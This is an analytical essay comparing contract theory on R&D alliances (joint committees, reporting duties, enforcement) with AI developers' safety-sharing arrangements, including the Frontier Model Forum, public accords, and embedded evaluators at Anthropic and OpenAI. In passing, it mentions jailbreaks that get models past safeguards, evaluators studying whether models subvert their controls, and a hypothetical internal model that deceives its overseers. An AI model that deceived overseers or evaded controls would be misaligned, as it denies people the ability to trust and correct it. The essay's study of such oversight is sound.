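Most of the partners who lost these cases had done something that left a trace, such as filing a patent application or running a factory. A partner who merely keeps quiet may leave none. To win a claim that a partner withheld information, a firm would normally have to prove that

- the contract required the partner to share this particular information;
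- the partner had the information when it was due;
- the partner did not hand it over, and no exception allowed it to hold it back; and
- the firm lost something as a result.

A precisely drafted clause can settle the first point. Proving what the partner knew is harder, because the evidence is in the partner's own files. A right to inspect those files helps only if someone wrote the result down and the firm knows where to look.

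In *Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008), which Gilson and colleagues discuss, a court penalized a company for not telling its partner about a problem. Hexion had agreed to buy Huntsman, another chemical company, for $10.6 billion. It could back out of the deal by paying $325 million, but only if it had used its "reasonable best efforts" to secure the bank loans. When the economy worsened, Hexion began to fear that the combined company would be insolvent. Without telling Huntsman, it obtained an expert opinion predicting insolvency and sent it to the banks, knowing that this would endanger the loans. The court held that the failure to raise the problem with Huntsman was enough by itself to make this a deliberate breach, which removed the $325 million limit on damages.

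Of these cases, the Hexion ruling best supports the idea that courts will enforce a duty to talk. Gilson and colleagues count it as low-powered enforcement because the court ordered Hexion to keep its promises about financing but did not order it to buy Huntsman. Hexion eventually paid $750 million to settle. Yet the court was enforcing a promise of best efforts, the kind of vague term that, under the theory, judges should leave alone in joint research. It could do so with confidence because there was a record of Hexion's letters and meetings with advisers. A scientist who decides not to mention a worrying result may leave no such record.

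Even if the firm proves that its partner withheld information, it must also show how much money it lost as a result. Suppose a laboratory learns in March that a compound damages the liver but doesn't tell its partner until September, and the partner spends $1 million a month on the compound in the meantime. Reliance damages are easily calculated as $6 million. But suppose the laboratory hides a promising compound instead. Its partner has wasted little or nothing, but has lost a share in a drug that might never have worked. Even under the Delaware rule, the partner would first have to prove that the drug would have made some profit.

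If one AI developer hid an alarming safety result from another, the second might be able to prove no greater loss than the cost of running the test itself. A court order to hand over the information may therefore be worth more than damages, provided it comes in time. Intergraph obtained such an order against Intel while their patent dispute was still going on, but Intergraph knew that Intel had cut it off, whereas a developer can't ask for a test result if it doesn't know that the test took place.

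## Whether real collaboration agreements work this way

Two firms can sign a contract full of reporting duties, never enforce them, and cooperate for some other reason. Evidence that such clauses are common therefore doesn't show that firms enforce them or that the clauses make partners cooperate. Researchers have shown that joint committees are common, at least in drug research. They have found few firms that expect to go to court over a collaboration, and they have hardly tested whether such clauses cause cooperation.

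### How common joint committees are

Gilson and colleagues built their theory on a handful of contracts. Jennejohn (2015), in *The Private Order of Innovation Networks*, examined a much broader range of alliance agreements, which are contracts for joint work between companies that remain independent. He found that many lacked the terms Gilson and colleagues describe, even where their theory predicts them.

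Jennejohn later collected 653 contracts for joint drug development, mostly from the filings of listed companies, for *Do Networks Govern Contracts?* (2022). He reports whether 545 of them set up a joint committee. Of these, 406 (about 75 per cent) set up at least one, and 212 (39 per cent) had a subcommittee for patents.

So Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers Squibb's steering committee was quite ordinary, but a committee is only one part of a braided contract. The count doesn't show how many committees had to decide unanimously, or how many contracts also required regular reports and laboratory visits. At most three-quarters of these contracts can match the Pharmacopeia prototype, and the true share may be much lower. The quarter with no committee are hard to explain under the theory, unless those projects involved little uncertainty.

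Like the collections that Gilson and colleagues used, the sample probably leaves out many small deals, because companies usually publish only contracts worth at least 5 per cent of their revenue. Jennejohn warns that the sample may also over-represent successful firms.

In a 2014 article, Gilson and colleagues argued that firms use precise rules when uncertainty is low, and looser standards when uncertainty is high but courts see many similar deals. They expect braiding when uncertainty is high and each deal is unusual, as in biotechnology. In *Braided Agreements and New Frontiers for Relational Contract Theory*, Jennejohn (2020) thinks this is broadly right about the differences between markets, but he objects that it can't explain why two biotechnology alliances would have different terms.

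### Leaks as well as cheating

Jennejohn argues that contracts differ because each pair of firms faces a different mixture of dangers and uses different terms for each danger. Gilson and colleagues concentrate on opportunism, such as cheating or holding up a partner for more money. Jennejohn adds spillovers, in which valuable knowledge leaks to a partner who can use it outside the joint project, or through that partner to a competitor. His third danger is "entropy", his word for what happens when teams working on connected tasks fall out of step.

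Spillovers are a particular problem when two firms jointly own an invention. Under American patent law, either owner may use the invention or license it to someone else without asking the other, unless they have agreed otherwise. iBio, a small biotechnology company, spent about ten years developing vaccines with the research organisation Fraunhofer. According to Jennejohn, Fraunhofer then used the technology they had developed together in a project with one of iBio's competitors. iBio sued in Delaware for breach of the licensing terms.

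A committee that must decide unanimously can prevent this kind of leak, because either firm can refuse to let the other license a joint invention. A firm can also use its veto to steer the research away from areas where it has other projects, or to block a decision about which inventions count as joint. The legal scholar Gordon Smith had earlier pointed out that a veto lets a firm slow down a project without breaking the contract. None of these uses requires the partners to trust each other more over time.

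To test the spillover account, Jennejohn looked at which contracts had committees. He used records of more than 32,000 drug-industry contracts from 1995 to 2015 to measure how well connected each partner was. Pfizer had 2,630 links to other organisations, while most firms had one or two. A well-connected partner offers more routes for a leak. If, for illustration, each of a partner's other alliances had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a laboratory's data, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 per cent with three other alliances and 45 per cent with thirty.

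The table shows which features of a deal were associated with committees after Jennejohn controlled for the other features. "No clear link" means the result was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Feature of the deal | Any joint committee | Patent subcommittee |
|---|---|---|
| Well-connected partners | More likely | More likely |
| Joint ownership of some new inventions | More likely | More likely |
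| Closely linked tasks | More likely | More likely |
| Advice from one of two leading law firms | More likely | More likely |
| An earlier deal between the same partners | No clear link | No clear link |
| An exclusive licence from one side only | No clear link | Less likely |
| High expected stock-market volatility | No clear link | No clear link |

The results fit Jennejohn's account, because spillovers should be worst when the partners are well connected and own inventions jointly. One-sided exclusive licences, which he uses to measure the risk of hold-ups, don't make a committee more likely. Committees also aren't clearly rarer between firms that have dealt with each other before, as they might be if their main purpose were to build trust between strangers.

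These results don't rule out the theory of braided contracts. Gilson and colleagues would also expect committees when tasks are closely linked. Stock-market volatility is a poor measure of the uncertainty they mean, because it is almost no help in predicting whether a particular compound will work. Well-connected firms are also experienced, and a company that has signed hundreds of alliances may put a committee in the next contract simply because its standard draft has one.

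Jennejohn acknowledges that his study can't establish causes. He also says it tests a different idea, that reputation can replace formal contracts, and doesn't directly address braiding. The directions of his results are more reliable than their sizes. He reads the figures as changes in probability, but a few of them exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

His interviews with 19 people, mostly lawyers and managers who worked on drug alliances, support the same conclusion as the figures. The interviewees consistently raised joint ownership and leaks as concerns. One said opportunism was a problem only in rare cases, with "an idiosyncratic founder at a small company". That could mean cheating was never much of a danger, or that the contracts prevent it.

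The line between spillovers and opportunism is also less sharp than Jennejohn makes it. If a partner knowingly passes joint technology to a competitor, that is both a spillover and cheating, much like Eli Lilly's secret projects with Emisphere's carriers. Other leaks involve no bad faith. A scientist who has seen a partner's failed experiments will remember them on her next project, and may avoid the same dead end without meaning to take anything. Trust between the firms does much less to prevent this kind of leak than to prevent cheating.

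Robert Scott, one of the three scholars who developed the theory, responded in a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend recent scholarship. He accepted that spillovers and entropy "add importantly to our understanding" of alliances, but called the resulting account less clean than braiding theory, though richer, and the empirical findings preliminary. He didn't dispute that many alliances lack the expected terms. His response concedes a good deal, because if a committee may exist mainly to stop leaks, finding one in a contract is no longer good evidence that the partners were trying to build trust.

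### Contracts that nobody expects to take to court

Firms often write long contracts with no intention of suing over them. For *Scaffolding* (2016), Hadfield and Bozovic interviewed people, nearly all of them senior executives, at 30 California businesses about how they managed an important outside relationship. Eighteen of the businesses considered themselves innovative and described a relationship that mattered to their innovation. These ranged from an advertising agency with ten employees to an equipment company with 75,000. The other twelve, all fairly small, described an important customer or supplier.

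Those twelve firms made or sold things like sweets, plastic bags and brakes, and they behaved much like the firms Stewart Macaulay had studied in the 1960s. They wrote few contracts, seldom looked at them, and settled problems by the customs of their trade. A clothing manufacturer's order form said that customers couldn't cancel, but the manufacturer let them cancel if the work had only just begun. If a shop refused the finished clothes, the manufacturer and its customer would restyle them for someone else or split the loss.

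The innovative firms took their contracts much more seriously. Many consulted lawyers from the start, updated the documents as the work changed, and went back to them whenever they disagreed. Yet they had almost as little interest in suing as the clothing manufacturer. They thought courts were too slow and expensive, and that damages would not reflect a joint technology's value. One consumer electronics executive said "I cite contracts all the time" but that neither side had "any intent to use this contract" in court. Like the other twelve, these firms mainly punished a bad partner by leaving or by letting its reputation suffer. A few thought they might sue if the whole company were at stake.

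Hadfield and Bozovic attribute this to customs that one group shared and the other lacked. Everyone in the clothing trade knows roughly when a customer may cancel. Firms making something new have no such customs, so they may honestly disagree about whether one of them has broken the agreement. Suppose a supplier delivers a device that is twice as fast as the partners had planned but uses three times as much power. Engineers could measure the speed and power use precisely and still not know whether the supplier had breached the contract.

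Firms can use a contract, and lawyers to interpret it, to judge whether one of them has breached their agreement. The lawyers on both sides have learned the same methods for filling gaps and reading vague terms, so they will often reach similar conclusions. Under the law, a party that alleges a breach loses if it can't prove one, so even unclear cases have an answer. If both firms accept the answer, they know when it is fair to walk away and when that would be an overreaction. Hadfield and Bozovic call this use of a contract "scaffolding", because it supports informal enforcement without needing a court to step in.

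In the earlier model of firms that misread each other's moves, scaffolding would make misreadings rarer. If the firms forgive one apparent defection in ten, cutting misreadings from one move in five to one in ten would raise cooperation from 61 to 68 per cent. The gain is useful but modest, and the firms would still need some other reason to be patient.

Scaffolding depends less on courts than braiding does. Gilson and colleagues want courts to enforce process duties but not vague promises of effort. On Hadfield and Bozovic's account, both kinds of clause can be useful even if no court ever enforces them. This would explain why drug companies promise "all reasonable efforts" in contracts that disclaim any guarantee of success. It also suggests that two firms could get some of the benefit of a braided contract from a document that isn't legally binding. One executive signed memoranda of understanding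 for the sake of clarity, knowing they were unenforceable.

Some of the interviews fit the theory badly. One contract barred a firm from using its partner's technology to improve its own, and the executive interviewed about it didn't know whether fixing a bug counted as an improvement. Asked how that kind of question was resolved, the executive answered, "It's really not." Another executive said that a firm rereading its contract would usually not tell its partner, because the partner might conclude that the firm was thinking of leaving. A contract does less to create a shared understanding when each firm studies it in private.

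The comparison between innovative and non-innovative firms is also loose. All the firms that called themselves non-innovative were fairly small, and Hadfield and Bozovic recruited some of the innovative ones through personal contacts. They didn't collect the contracts or check how the relationships turned out. Their interviews are good evidence that some firms rely on contracts they never expect to enforce, but not of how common this is or whether it helps.

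### Where reputation does the work

Bernstein found in *Beyond Relational Contracts* (2015) that large manufacturers in the American Midwest also rely little on the courts. They buy parts under master supply agreements, long documents that cover warranties, confidentiality, who owns the tools and other matters. Like Deere's 2001 contract with Stanadyne, many of these agreements commit neither side until the manufacturer places an order. One manufacturer called its agreement "not a contract to buy" but a description of how the two firms would do business.

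These agreements do set out many procedures. They incorporate quality manuals that specify how the supplier must make the parts and what the manufacturer's staff may do in the supplier's factory. But the manufacturer writes the manuals, and it can usually end the contract when it likes. Many agreements allow this at any time if the manufacturer covers the supplier's reasonable costs. Many also have a competition clause, which gives the supplier 90 days to produce a plan to match a better or cheaper part available elsewhere. If it doesn't, it can lose the business. Deere's later agreement with Stanadyne, from 2007, has such a clause.

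One supplier told Bernstein that the value of a long contract lay in its clauses on termination and competition. Another told an earlier researcher that customers had often broken long-term agreements when business conditions changed. Both remarks suggest that a manufacturer's power to take its business elsewhere matters more than its legal duties.

Bernstein argues that the supplier has some protection because the firms in this market know each other. If a manufacturer treats one supplier badly, other suppliers may hear of it and charge more. She calls this network governance, and thinks it lets firms make commitments that neither a court nor a single relationship could support.

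The drug industry seems to be different. Jennejohn found that better-connected drug firms used more committees, and his interviewees said reputation played a small role. One said that a company's reputation depends on who is running it, and that person can change. Connections that spread news of bad behaviour can also spread technical secrets. Such leaks are probably the greater worry for drug companies, which keep looking for new partners. Only 23 per cent of the alliances in Jennejohn's sample were between firms that had dealt with each other before.

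The executives in California cared a great deal about reputation, even though many of them worked in high technology. The studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Jennejohn's interviewees were mostly describing how they draft contracts. A manager could ignore reputation when drafting a contract and still worry about it when tempted to cheat.

### How often anyone sues

Court records contain little evidence that collaborating firms often enforce their duties to each other. *Contract Remedies for New-Economy Collaborations* reports that many thousands of ventures between firms try to develop new products and many fail, yet the case reports are "almost silent" about them. The article argues that this is because contract law has no good remedy against a partner who neglects its share of the early research or reports the results inaccurately. If so, the theory has a serious problem,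 because accurate reporting is one of the main duties a braided contract is supposed to make enforceable.

The shortage of cases may have other explanations. Firms may settle their disputes or take them to private arbitration, and some may behave well because they know a partner could sue. The shortage therefore doesn't show whether the law works very well or hardly at all. The Lilly and iBio cases show that a small firm will sue when it believes a partner has misused its technology, but neither case was mainly about a late report or a refused visit.

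Jennejohn also disagrees with Gilson and colleagues about how judges handle disputes. He argues that courts use several legal doctrines at once to deal with whatever has gone wrong, rather than holding back to protect the partners' informal relationship. Contracts can also provide several ways to resolve disputes. A 2011 agreement between the drug companies Janssen and Pharmacyclics sends some disputes to a federal court and others to one of two private procedures, depending on the subject. Firms would have little need for such an elaborate system if they wanted courts to do as little as possible.

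### Whether committees make partners cooperate

Some of Jennejohn's interviewees did say that committees change how people behave. One described the steering committee as an early warning that the science wasn't working, and thought committees succeed in practice because "nobody wants to escalate this to their boss". Another mentioned the embarrassment of taking a dispute to senior executives. Gilson and colleagues had predicted this effect with little evidence beyond Macaulay's remarks about salespeople.

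In one alliance manager's example, a partner asked whether it could start a related project with another company, which would have meant sharing materials and technology with an outsider. The alliance manager and the patent subcommittee began working on the problem, the firms brought in their lawyers, and they eventually agreed on an arrangement. The partner could have gone ahead quietly, as Lilly did, and the example doesn't show whether it would still have asked if there had been no committee.

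The people Jennejohn interviewed also had reasons to think well of committees. Eleven of the 19 were current or former partners at law firms, and four managed alliances for drug companies. Such people design committees or work with them daily. A bench scientist might disagree about how much the meetings help.

Evidence about trust comes from American weapons buying. Normally, the Department of Defense writes a description of the work, invites companies to bid, and checks the bids itself. In what it calls "alpha contracting", it picks one supplier at the start and the two sides write the description, the invitation and the proposal together. Jennejohn presents this as a braided contract at the negotiating stage.

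His main example is a gliding missile the Navy and Air Force began planning in the late 1980s. The two sides used a chart to separate the requirements the government would not change from those they could work out together. Once they had a draft, nobody could change it without approval from a joint board, on which each side had five main representatives. A second board dealt with costs, and a panel of senior officers and company executives settled what the boards could not. A 1997 case study of the project concluded that working this way appeared to build trust, which carried over into the missile's development.

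For contrast, Jennejohn describes how the Navy ordered the USS Monitor, an ironclad warship, during the American Civil War. The engineer John Ericsson promised to build it for $275,000 in 100 days, and the Navy's board accepted verbally. The next day, Ericsson and his partners began hiring suppliers. The board then demanded a full refund if the ship failed. The partners signed after a board member assured them that the Navy had never intended them to suffer.

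The missile project, unlike the drug contracts, suggests that firms sometimes use formal procedures even when they already have a strong relationship. The government and a major weapons supplier often know each other well and expect to do more business, so the threat of losing future contracts should already keep both honest. The parties to the missile project still built an elaborate system of committees.

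The case study doesn't show that the committees produced the trust. It had no similar project without committees for comparison, and the government had already become comfortable with the supplier before it dropped the competition. Weapons buying is heavily regulated, so officials may set up boards because they have to account for public money. With only one supplier, they also need some way to control the price. The account mentions no duty that either side could have enforced in court while the boards were at work, so it can't show whether legal backing made a difference.

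In Jennejohn's figures, drug alliances were more likely to have a committee if either of two leading law firms, Cooley or WilmerHale, had advised on the deal. Some alliances may therefore have a committee largely because of their lawyers' habits. A better test might compare alliances these firms advised with similar ones that had different lawyers, to see which lasted longer, shared more data or ended in dispute less often. The comparison would still be imperfect, since stronger companies may hire the leading law firms. Committee minutes would help, because they could show whether a disputed experiment went ahead, who changed their mind and what evidence persuaded them.

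## What AI developers have agreed to share, and what binds them

AI developers have made many safety promises since 2025, but a rival could enforce hardly any of them. The closest match to a braided contract is a group of agreements that let outside evaluators (organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour) work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements provide for access and reports, and at least one has a procedure for taking disagreements to senior people. But they are between a developer and an evaluator, and do not include rival developers.

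| Arrangement | What developers must share | Who reviews it | How they handle disagreement | Could anyone sue? | Who may leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (March 2025) | Nothing, because sharing is voluntary | Other member firms | Terms unpublished | Perhaps over a leak, but not over silence | Terms unpublished |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models (summer 2025) | No published duty | Each tested the other's models | No known procedure | No published terms to sue on | It was a single exercise |
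| White House accord (September 2026) | Nothing with rivals; each signer hires an auditor | The auditor and a committee of the signer's board | No known procedure | No, the pledges are voluntary | Any signer |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Alerts about serious incidents | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | No known procedure | Very unlikely | Any signer, in practice |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Probably incident reports | Probably certified auditors | Unsettled | Depends on the membership terms | Unsettled |
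| METR at Anthropic (October 2026) | Internal tools and information | METR | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions | Unclear | Probably either side |
| Transluce at OpenAI (November 2026) | Selected models, tests and records | Transluce | Appeal to OpenAI's executives and a board committee | OpenAI has more to sue over than Transluce | The pilot ends after six weeks |

### Sharing that nobody has to do

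The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that leading AI developers launched in July 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all the member firms signed an agreement on sharing safety information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what it covers:

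- Vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards.
- Threats, such as attempts to break into a model or tamper with it.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, attack computer systems or act without human direction.

The agreement's scope is fairly precise, but sharing is voluntary, so a member that finds a jailbreak and doesn't share it breaks no promise. In *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion of sharing between laboratories, one participant notes that the full agreement isn't public and that outsiders can't tell whether or how anyone will enforce it.

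Members of the Frontier Model Forum probably have obligations to each other once they have shared information. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, describes legal arrangements that keep the exchange confidential and protect intellectual property, so a firm that misused another member's information might face a claim. If so, the agreement protects whatever a firm chooses to share but doesn't require it to share anything. The contract between Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers Squibb both required sharing and protected the shared information.

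The same update reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance on biology and computer security prompts that could have legitimate or harmful uses. This is encouraging, but the Forum is describing its own work and gives no figures. In May 2026, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (2026) still called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing.

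A voluntary system also makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer finds something worth sharing in half of all months. It will be silent in 50 per cent of months if it shares everything, and in 60 per cent if it hides one finding in five. The other members would need about twelve years of observations to tell which it was doing with ordinary statistical confidence. A duty to file a report every month, even an empty one, would make a missing report a provable breach, though it would still be hard to prove that a report was false.

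### Cooperation without a continuing duty

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) published its findings that August and called the exercise the first of its kind. Because the companies compete, each had good reason to look for faults in the other's models.

The exercise started small, in line with the theory. Any customer could already use the released models, so neither company had to reveal much secret information. But the models that most need outside evaluation are often still in training or used only internally. Neither company seems to have published a contract for the exercise, and neither would have broken a known promise by refusing to repeat it.

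On 5 December 2026, the two companies issued their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Both also brought forward their own adoption of newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027.

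The two companies' agreement on what to disclose is impressive, because either could have tried to take the credit by publishing first. But publishing the methods could have harmed both companies along with everyone else, so they had no obvious need for a binding contract. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what they would do when one of them could gain by not cooperating. If there is a private agreement behind the statement, its terms are unpublished.

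### Promises to the public

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a form of self-regulation based on independent audits and internal controls.

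The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each signer is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

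The pledges are voluntary, so nobody could enforce them in court, even though it is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December. The companies also set no date for the auditors to finish. A signer could hire an auditor on 30 December, show it almost nothing and still keep its pledge. The White House could pressure a company that did this, but it is hard to say how much it would care, since Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" about two weeks before the signing.

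Six countries and ten companies signed a separate declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

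The promise to share alerts comes close to a process duty. It would be much more useful if the signers had defined a serious incident and set a deadline, in hours, for reporting one. Without these, a company that waits three months can say it was still investigating, or that the incident wasn't serious. Its rivals may think this is an excuse, but they have no agreed standard to judge it by.

### The planned standards authority

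A body with real members and rules could fill some of these gaps. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing one before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies' safety talks had been going on for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver, but Anthropic took a different view.

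The companies first wanted federal oversight for the body. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration. The companies then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They don't appear to have launched it by early December.

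The proposed body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to the reports that Stan summarises, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies haven't explained how it would enforce the standards.

That gap matters because the plan is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA's power to fine or expel a firm is a serious threat because the law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to belong. A private AI body would have no such law, so a developer could decline to join.

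Still, the members could give the body some power by agreeing in a contract to file reports, admit inspectors and pay fines set by an independent panel. The body could then sue a member that refused. This would come much closer than any current arrangement to making rivals' process duties enforceable. The rules for leaving would matter a great deal, because a developer facing an awkward inspection would be tempted to resign the day before. Its duties would therefore have to continue for some time after it gave notice, much as Bristol-Myers had to keep paying for two more quarters if it left after a deadlock.

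### A proposed limit on capability

In a more ambitious proposal, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on 30 November 2026 that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

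OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If *L* is the model's average prediction error, which researchers call its loss, then

perplexity = *e*^*L*.

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next pieces of text. If training reduces *L* from 2.08 to 1.79, perplexity falls from 8 to 6. A limit might bar developers from training a model to a perplexity below 6 until they have agreed that its safeguards are good enough.

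A number like this looks attractive in a contract because an arbitrator can check it. But the parties would have to measure it on the same text, which nobody had trained on beforehand. OpenAI published its record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, using its own code as the test text. Rivals can't check those figures without access to the code. An independent evaluator could hold a secret test text for everyone, but each developer would have to let it measure models that are still in training.

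Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected that limiting perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. As with any proxy in a contract, each party would have a reason to improve whatever the rule leaves out.

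Neither company has promised the other anything yet. Nobody has agreed on a limit, who would judge the safeguards, or what would happen to a developer that went ahead anyway. But one company disclosed figures it could have kept private, and its rival did the same twelve days later. Under the theory of braided contracts, these disclosures would be a good start, because each company learned something about the other at fairly low risk.

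### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed a way to check such promises. Every frontier AI developer would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify its safety commitments and report incidents (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei called this the key step in making any commitment to slow development verifiable. The evaluators' access would therefore support a later agreement between rivals, but Anthropic committed to granting it without waiting for one.

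In October, Anthropic began giving METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, access to internal information relevant to the company's safety work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all of this information because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR can see more of it than the public can, and can publish its own assessment. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, on narrower terms.

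Altman promised employee-like access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors:

- Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the systems that control them.
- Transluce, a non-profit, has a six-week pilot starting in early December. It will assess OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
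- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and later to test its monitoring.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

Some of these terms are firmer than others. OpenAI wrote that it "intends" to carry out the two assessments with METR, and that the two organisations had only "preliminarily agreed" on the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

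### What the evaluators may see

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They can also read selected internal tests, many transcripts of earlier runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. OpenAI must approve the staff in advance. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to give it.

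That last term weakens the agreement considerably. Under the Pharmacopeia contract, either firm could insist on reasonable access to the data on every compound in the project, whereas Transluce can insist only on the access it has already negotiated, which it says isn't comparable to an employee's. However, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

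NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if Apollo's staff are approached by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, they must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. She said interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

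Von Arx has a strong point, because an employee may not share a worry if a manager has to know first. OpenAI also has reason for caution, since someone who can read every internal message will learn a great deal unrelated to safety. But OpenAI could limit the subjects that assessors may discuss without controlling whom they talk to.

The scope can also prove too narrow. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to tell whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. A drug laboratory in that position could ask an arbitrator to enforce its right to inspect, whereas Apollo's known remedy is to explain the problem in public.

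### Who settles a disagreement

Transluce takes disagreements about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to that committee directly.

This resembles the contract referee mechanism, but it is one-sided. When the Pharmacopeia committee was deadlocked, the two firms' vice presidents had to face each other. A Transluce researcher has to persuade people who all belong to OpenAI or its connected foundation. The committee on OpenAI's side may well be fair, and it will receive the unredacted report, so executives can't easily hide a bad finding from it. But Transluce has no veto to match OpenAI's control over access. If everyone at OpenAI refuses, Transluce can accept the decision, publicise it or leave.

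### What they may publish

The evaluators write their own reports, subject to several restrictions:

- Redaction. OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
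- Unreleased models. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Conversations. Apollo may not publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- Delay. OpenAI can request a delay before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that its principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems first.

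The ban on disclosing results about unreleased models is probably the restriction that harms a rival most. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its overseers, OpenAI's board committee will learn this but Anthropic won't. Delaying disclosure is easier to defend, because publishing a security flaw before anyone has fixed it could help an attacker.

Despite these restrictions, the evaluators have a right to explain what is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the arrangement. It lets readers know that evidence was withheld, which a silent redaction would not, though it doesn't reveal the evidence itself.

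METR has already used such a right at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, and they added a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic told them the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

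Readers therefore got METR's conclusions without much of the evidence for them. For a rival, the advantage over direct exchange is that an evaluator can report on a danger without passing on the technical knowledge behind it, but the rival has to trust METR's judgement.

Gyges thinks nobody should, because METR is too small, too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's comparison with the examiners who work inside banks is also generous, since a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

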